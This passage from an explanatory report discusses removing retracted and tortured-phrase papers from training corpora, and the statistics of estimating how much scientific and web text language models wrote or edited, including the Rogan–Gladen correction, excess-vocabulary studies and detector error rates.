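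Filtering on the Problematic Paper Screener's whole list of fingerprints would be much worse. By the earlier estimate, about 620,000 articles match at least one fingerprint, but the screener lists only about 26,000 articles. Deleting every article with at least one match would therefore remove roughly 23 unlisted articles for each listed one.

Such filters can delete text they weren't meant to catch, as happened when Google built the corpus C4. Google removed every web page that contained any word from a public list of obscene and sexual terms. In 2021 Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined a sample of the deleted pages and found that only about 31% were mainly sexual. Others were about medicine, science, law or politics. The filter also removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% of those in White-aligned English.

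A list of error phrases would remove less legitimate text than a list of rude words, since "arbitrary timberland" has far fewer legitimate uses than a single rude word. But the losses could be just as uneven. Most of the legitimate text removed for containing "brain organization" would come from neuroscience, and most of that removed for "substantial metals" would come from authors who rely on translation software. Even if the losses were a tiny fraction of the corpus, they could be a large part of one subject.

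### Removing papers by identifier

A developer can instead remove specific papers, using the identifiers in a list of retractions or in the screener's table. This keeps news reports about the phrases in the corpus, along with legitimate papers that happen to match one fingerprint.

Gracia estimates that peS2o contains about 12,200 of the 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022, or roughly one in three. For 79% of a sample of 145, nothing in the corpus mentioned the retraction. Of the retraction notices for the matching papers, 22% cited paper mills or manipulated peer review and 11% cited plagiarism.

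The estimate is probably good enough to judge the scale of the problem. The papers were matched by title and year, and a check of 150 matches found 145 correct. However, an AI model did almost all the checking, and Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool.

A retraction list misses most of the relevant papers, since publishers had retracted only about 35% of the screener's flagged papers by September 2026. The screener's table would catch more but would include some mistakes. These mistakes are less serious than in a misconduct case, because leaving a paper out of a training corpus is not an accusation against its author. Identifiers also do not help with copies on ordinary web pages, which usually lack them.

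Some retracted papers contain correct information, such as those that copied sound work. A developer who deletes them loses that information unless the original is also in the corpus. The developer could instead keep the text and attach a warning about the problem, so that the model trains on both.

Models seem to need such warnings. *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* (Khedkar) reports an experiment in which Mike Thelwall and colleagues asked ChatGPT to assess 217 retracted or disputed articles 30 times each. None of the 6,510 answers mentioned a retraction or a serious concern. Thelwall later asked three other models directly whether 161 retracted articles had been retracted, and they wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases (*Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, 2026).

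Gracia tested labels on passages of EU law by giving five models the original and corrected versions side by side and asking which one applied. Without labels, the models were right 53% of the time, hardly better than guessing. With labels giving the date and identifying the correction, the four larger models were right at least 99% of the time. This was an easy test, because the labels practically gave away the answer. The labels were also part of the question, so the result does not show that labels in the training data would work as well.

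### Repairing the scan

If the error came from a bad scan, someone can process the page again with software that recognises columns. This keeps the whole article, removes the nonsense phrase and corrects all the other lines that ran together. It would be the best remedy for the two 1950s articles behind "vegetative electron microscopy", and it would take little work only because somebody has already found them.

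Correcting the publisher's copy does not change the copies others have already made. Gracia found the same problem in a legal dataset built from EU acts as they were first published. The search could test 2,082 passages that the EU had officially corrected, and 1,989 of them were still in the dataset with the error. Developers would have to collect the corrected article and delete the old version.

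Automatically replacing the phrase throughout a corpus would be quicker, but it would damage documents that discuss the phrase. For example, a notice that "vegetative" should read "scanning" would then say that "scanning" should read "scanning".

Repairing tortured phrases this way would do harm. If a developer changed "arbitrary timberland" back to "random forest", a spun paper would read like a normal one. The model would learn the right term, but the copied or invented results would stay in the corpus, and the next auditor would have no phrase to search for.

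## From phrase counts to an estimate of how much text is machine-made

Suppose an auditor searches a million web pages for leftover chatbot phrases, reads every hit, and finds 20 pages where someone pasted in a chatbot's reply. At least 20 pages are then machine-made, but the total could as easily be 20,000 or 200,000. Most people who publish chatbot text delete these phrases or never copy them, and nobody knows what share leave them in. That share also changes whenever a company rewords its chatbot's replies or a phrase becomes notorious.

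### The standard correction

A search flags two kinds of document: machine-made ones that kept a phrase, and others that match by mistake. If specificity is one minus the false-positive rate, then:

observed share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

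If a search finds 20 hits per million documents, the observed share is 0.00002. If one machine-made document in 1,000 keeps an error phrase and there are no false hits, the true share of machine-made documents is 0.00002 / 0.001, or 2%. If only one in 10,000 keeps a phrase, the estimate rises to 20%. If one in 1,000 keeps a phrase but there are ten false hits per million, the estimate is (0.00002 − 0.00001) / (0.001 − 0.00001), or about 1% instead of 2%.

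| Machine-made documents that keep a phrase | No false hits | Ten false hits per million |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 in 100 | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2% | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 11% |

Reading the hits removes the false ones but leaves recall uncertain, and a bigger search doesn't help much either. For 20 hits, the 95% range from chance alone is about 12 to 31, so the 2% estimate could be anything from 1.2% to 3.1%. Searching a billion pages would nearly remove that uncertainty, but it wouldn't help decide between 2% and 20%, which depends on recall.

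In a phrase search, the denominator, which is the share of machine-made documents that contain the phrase, is about 0.001 or less. Dividing by it multiplies any error in the numerator by about a thousand or more. An estimate for a whole population therefore needs a feature that most machine-made documents have.

### Excess vocabulary

Language models overuse certain ordinary words, which appear in far more documents than pasted greetings do. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed an idea from studies of excess deaths during the COVID pandemic. Using 15.1 million PubMed abstracts, they calculated how often each word would have appeared in 2024 if the trend from 2021 to 2022 had continued, then subtracted this expected frequency from the actual one.

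In 2024, "delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. "Potential" rose by a smaller factor, but it is so common that the increase amounted to 5.2% of all abstracts. Presumably at least that share of abstracts had gone through a language model. New research topics also change vocabulary, but mostly by adding nouns such as "coronavirus". The words that became unexpectedly common in 2024 were almost all style words, and two thirds of those were verbs.

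To raise the lower bound, the team counted abstracts containing at least one word from a set. The excess was 13.6% for a set of 291 rarer words and 13.4% for a separate set of ten common words, including "crucial" and "insights". The average, 13.5%, corresponds to at least 200,000 papers a year.

This figure is too low because a model-edited abstract may contain none of the words, or may contain one that its author would have used anyway. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) corrects for the second problem with what is in effect the Rogan–Gladen correction, using a word's expected frequency in human-written text as the false-positive rate and its frequency in model-edited text as the recall.

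The word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025, against an expected 33%, an excess of 17 percentage points. Nobody knows how often it appears in model-edited abstracts, but the frequency can't exceed 100%. Dividing the excess by the largest possible denominator, 1 − 0.33, gives 0.17 / 0.67, so models had helped with at least 25% of abstracts. The team then looked for a set of words so broad that almost every model-edited text contains at least one. Recall is then close to 100%, and the lower bound should be close to the true share of model-edited abstracts.

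They applied this to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers from 2017 to 2025:

| Text examined | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Abstract | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full paper | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

A paper counts in the bottom row if a model helped to write or edit any part of it, so one paragraph polished by a model can be enough. In random 255-word passages, the team found signs of a model in 68% of those from discussion sections but only 32% of those from methods sections. The 89% is therefore not the share of biomedical text that models wrote. Desaire and colleagues arrived at a much lower estimate, 1% to 3% of introductions, but they counted only those that ChatGPT had written or heavily edited.

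Broad word sets make the estimate more sensitive to changes in human vocabulary. With one of the team's sets, 83% of papers already contained a marker word in 2022 and 95% did in 2025, which gave an estimate of 68%. But people may have picked up the words from reading chatbot text. If 90% of unaided papers would now contain one, the estimate falls to (0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90), or 50%. A simulation by Holzwarth and colleagues recovered the true share to within two percentage points, but it assumed that human vocabulary had stayed the same. They expect such borrowing to have a smaller and slower effect than direct editing by chatbots, and they cite a mid-2025 Wiley survey in which over 70% of respondents used language models for help with writing. The survey is reassuring, although people who use these tools may also be more willing to answer questions about them.

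### Mixtures of word frequencies

The other main approach for papers is to try to measure recall instead of bounding it. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying large language model usage in scientific papers*, made their own sample of machine-made text. They gave a model paragraphs from old papers and had it reduce each one to an outline, then expand the outline into a full paragraph, so that the sample covered the same subjects as the human originals.

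They treat a new collection as a mixture of the two kinds of text:

observed distribution = (1 − α) × human distribution + α × model distribution

α is the share of sentences that models have modified. If a word appears in 1% of human sentences, 5% of the model's sentences and 2% of the new sentences, α is (2 − 1) / (5 − 1), or 25%. The real method uses the full vocabulary and picks the α that makes the observed sentences most probable.

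In tests on mixtures with known shares of machine-made text between 0% and 25%, the estimate was off by less than 3.5 percentage points. A sentence counts as machine-made if ChatGPT altered it substantially, beyond spelling and grammar. Having a model proofread some abstracts raised the estimate by only about one point.

By September 2024, an estimated 22.5% of sentences in computer-science abstracts were machine-made, compared with 7.7% in mathematics abstracts and 8.9% in abstracts from *Nature* and its sister journals. The computer-science estimate for November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, was 2.4%, which is presumably the method's false-positive rate.

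The false-positive rate can be much higher for some kinds of paper. Elazar and Antoniak, in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026), ran an earlier version of the method on computer-science preprints from 2020 to 2022. It wrongly classified 1.9% of ordinary papers and 13.1% of review papers as machine-made. They therefore applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to later years. With a false-positive rate of 13.1% and perfect recall, for instance, an observed share of 20% among reviews would be corrected to (0.20 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131), or about 8%.

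Elazar and Antoniak's corrected 2025 estimates were 18.9% for ordinary papers and 28.2% for reviews. Pangram, a commercial detector, flagged 23.3% and 43.3% respectively, and none of the papers from before ChatGPT. The 18.9% is lower than the 22.5% that Liang and colleagues found a year earlier, but this doesn't mean use has declined, because Elazar and Antoniak used only adjectives, corrected for false positives and estimated a share of papers instead of sentences.

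The mixture method's estimates depend heavily on the sample of machine-made text. Holzwarth and colleagues mention two such studies of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 that produced estimates of 35% and 18%, apparently because they used different prompts and models. Research on machine style offers limited help in choosing better samples. In *Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (2025), Terčon and Dobrovoljc reviewed 44 studies, of which 25 used GPT-3.5, 40 looked at English, and only nine tried more than one prompt.

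### A quarter of the crawlable web

The largest estimate for the web appeared in October 2026. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, examined 5,118,347 pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. A simple random sample would have contained few pages from the best-connected sites, so they sorted websites into six tiers by how many important sites link to them. They sampled sites from each tier, then pages from each of those sites, and weighted the results to match the whole crawl.

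The estimate excludes pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, as well as anything behind a login, which Common Crawl does not collect. It counts a page as machine-made if a language model wrote or revised its text.

The team ran two detectors, an open version of Pangram on all the pages and a program called Binoculars on those with English text. They estimated false-positive rates from the 30 snapshots before 2022, assuming that language models had written hardly any of the web's text by then. The open version of Pangram wrongly flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. It did much worse on these pages than in standard tests, where the team had set it to wrongly flag only 1% of human text.

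The detector's recall, estimated from collections of text with known authorship, was about 72.5% for fully machine-written English text but only 36.3% for other languages. The estimate excludes a collection that resembled the detector's training data. Including it would have raised the apparent recall to 89.9% and understated the share of machine-made pages by about a fifth.

Some invented flag rates show how much the correction matters. If the detector flags 27% of English-only pages, the true share is (0.27 − 0.045) / (0.725 − 0.045), or 33%. If it flags 40% of mixed-language pages, the true share is (0.40 − 0.285) / (0.725 − 0.285), or 26%. Without the correction, the mixed-language pages would appear to contain more machine-made text than the English-only pages.

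Visokay and colleagues used the same principle in a statistical model that estimates all these rates together, with separate error rates for different kinds of page. They concluded that about 24% of eligible pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, with a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share was 32.8% for English-only pages and 17.0% for pages without English. It was 29.5% on .com sites and about 6% on .edu and .gov sites.

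These shares cover all pages in the crawl, including old ones, so the share among newly written pages should be higher. A study of new English-language pages in the Internet Archive found a share of about 35% by mid-2025.

The range of 1.5 percentage points is probably too narrow, because pages on the same site tend to resemble each other and the statistical model largely leaves this out. More importantly, nobody can measure recall on the real pages, and much of the test material was written by 2023 language models. If the detectors catch a smaller share of text from newer models, the true figure could be well above 24%. The estimate also rests mainly on one detector, because Binoculars was almost useless on web pages. It flagged about the same share of human pages as of machine-made ones, so the denominator of the correction, recall plus specificity minus one, was close to zero.

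The headline figures measure different things:

| Study | Collection | What counts as machine-made | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Kobak and colleagues | Biomedical abstracts, 2024 | An abstract that went through a language model | At least 13.5% |
| Holzwarth and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, December 2025 | A paper with any model-assisted writing or editing | 89% |
| Liang and colleagues | Computer-science abstracts, September 2024 | A sentence that a model substantially altered | 22.5% |
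| Visokay and colleagues | Web pages, August 2026 | A page with AI-generated or AI-edited text | About 24% |

### How much phrase searches miss

*Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature* (Glynn, 2024) describes the first 500 papers in Academ-AI, far fewer than any of these estimates. The lower bound for biomedicine was 200,000 model-assisted papers in 2024 alone, 400 times as many.

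The newer estimates widen the gap. If all 1.5 million papers that PubMed adds each year resembled the open-access ones, models would have helped with about 1.4 million abstracts from 2023 to 2025. Academ-AI had grown to about 1,050 papers by May 2026, or one for every 1,300 of those abstracts. This ratio overstates how much the search finds, because Academ-AI covers every field and the 1.4 million abstracts are only from biomedicine.

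The ratio suggests that recall of 1 in 1,000 is a more realistic assumption than 1 in 100. It doesn't directly give the share of papers that keep a phrase, because there may be many leftover phrases that nobody has found, and an author who used a model only to correct grammar may never have had a phrase to delete.

The web estimate allows a similar check. If 24% of pages are machine-made and a search returns 20 genuine hits per million pages, then about one machine-made page in 12,000 still contains an error phrase. An auditor who had assumed one in 1,000 would have estimated that only 2% of pages were machine-made.

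The Problematic Paper Screener's counts can't be compared with any of these figures because most of its phrases come from text spinners, while the population estimates concern language models.

### What phrases still do better

Kobak and colleagues state that their method can't identify individual abstracts, so an excess of "delves" in a million abstracts doesn't help an editor judge one suspicious manuscript. Small collections are also a problem, because a change in the vocabulary of a journal that publishes 40 papers a year could easily be chance.

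A detector can misclassify many individual documents even when the overall estimate is good. About 20% of the mixed-language web pages were machine-made in August 2026. With recall of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 28.5%, only 39% of the flagged pages would be machine-made. The same calculation for English-only pages gives 89%. The statistical correction works because the errors are predictable across many documents, but it doesn't show which flags are wrong.

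A writer whose text is flagged can't do much to contest the score either. In October 2026 the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a detector had flagged nearly all of it. The writer denied using AI, and there was no obvious way to settle the matter. If the story had contained a leftover phrase such as "as of my last knowledge update", anyone could have verified that by reading it.

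Phrases such as "regenerate response" and "vegetative electron microscopy" also pointed investigators to a particular tool or printed page to examine, which the frequency of "crucial" does not do.

### When a trend in phrase counts misleads

The number of genuine hits depends on three things:

hits = documents searched × share that is machine-made × share of those that keep a phrase

Suppose an index holds a million papers from each year. In the first year, 10% are machine-made and one in 1,000 of those contains a leftover error phrase, which gives 100 hits. Two years later, the machine-made share has tripled to 30%, but only one in 6,000 of those papers contains such a phrase, so the number of hits falls by half to 50.

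Several ordinary changes can distort a trend in this way:

- **The catalogue grows.** New phrases bring new hits, as they did for the Problematic Paper Screener, even if authors behave exactly as before.
- **The tools change.** Running one fixed list on every year avoids the first problem, but the list finds fewer and fewer papers as labels such as "regenerate response" go out of use.
- **Authors learn what to delete.** According to Liang and colleagues, peer reviewers have started to treat "delve" as a sign that an author isn't a native English speaker, and writers now try to remove such words.
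- **The index changes.** If a database adds the full text of another million papers, the number of hits may double. Dividing by the number of searchable papers helps, unless the new ones come from journals with unusually careless proofreading. It is safer to follow the same journals over time.

Document length also affects phrase counts, since a longer text has more room for a mistake. In the open-access biomedical papers, the median full text has 5,156 words and the median abstract 248. A database that switches from abstracts to full texts will therefore return many more hits from the same papers.

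Population methods have some of the same problems. Authors who avoid "delve" lower the vocabulary estimates too. Detectors work better on longer text, and the share of web pages with at least 300 words rose from 49% to 54% between 2019 and 2026. A raw count of flagged pages would therefore have risen a little even if nothing else had changed, so Visokay and colleagues accounted for page length in their model.

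### How to measure how often phrases survive

None of these population studies measured how often an error phrase remains in the finished text. To measure this, a calibration study would need documents with a record of how they were written, so that researchers know which ones are machine-made without relying on a phrase or a detector.

One small collection of this kind already exists: AITDNA, which Visokay and colleagues used to compare detectors. It has 353 English essays and scientific texts by recruited authors. They wrote 258 of these together with current language models, and the collection records how much of each text the model produced. Anyone could search these 258 texts for leftovers, but finding none would only put the survival rate below about 1.2% by the 3/n rule, and the plausible rates are far lower.

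A larger study could record the text at each stage. Suppose half of a chatbot's replies contain a recognisable greeting or warning, authors copy it one time in 50, they miss it in proofreading one time in five, and the journal misses it half the time. The survival rate is then 1/2 × 1/50 × 1/5 × 1/2, or 1 in 1,000. With a separate figure for each stage, researchers could tell why the rate had changed, for example because journals had started to screen submissions.

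The researchers would have to fix their list of phrases in advance and not tell the authors what they were looking for, because authors who knew would proofread for it. They would also need many documents. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, a study of 10,000 machine-made texts should find about ten that still contain a listed phrase, and the 95% range would run from roughly 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the same precision takes 100,000 texts. That is too many to collect from recruited volunteers, so a publisher or the owner of a writing program would probably have to supply the records, with the authors' consent.

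Researchers could roughly estimate the survival rate on the web, meaning the share of machine-made pages that still contain a leftover phrase, with less work by searching the sampled pages that Visokay and colleagues plan to release. A typical snapshot contributes about 72,000 pages, so the latest one may contain around 15,000 machine-made ones. Searching those for a fixed list of phrases would find about 15 pages if the survival rate is 1 in 1,000, and one or two if it is 1 in 10,000. Dividing the weighted rate of genuine hits by the estimated share of pages that are machine-made, 24%, would give the survival rate. Researchers should search all the pages, not only those the detector flagged, because a detector may well flag a page more readily if it contains a chatbot's apology.

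Snapshots from before 2022 could provide a false-positive rate, but only for accidental matches. Nobody quoted "as an AI language model" in news reports before ChatGPT existed, so someone would still have to read the recent hits and separate quotation from use. A survival rate from 2026 would also be a poor guide to pages from 2023, when fewer people knew which phrases to delete.
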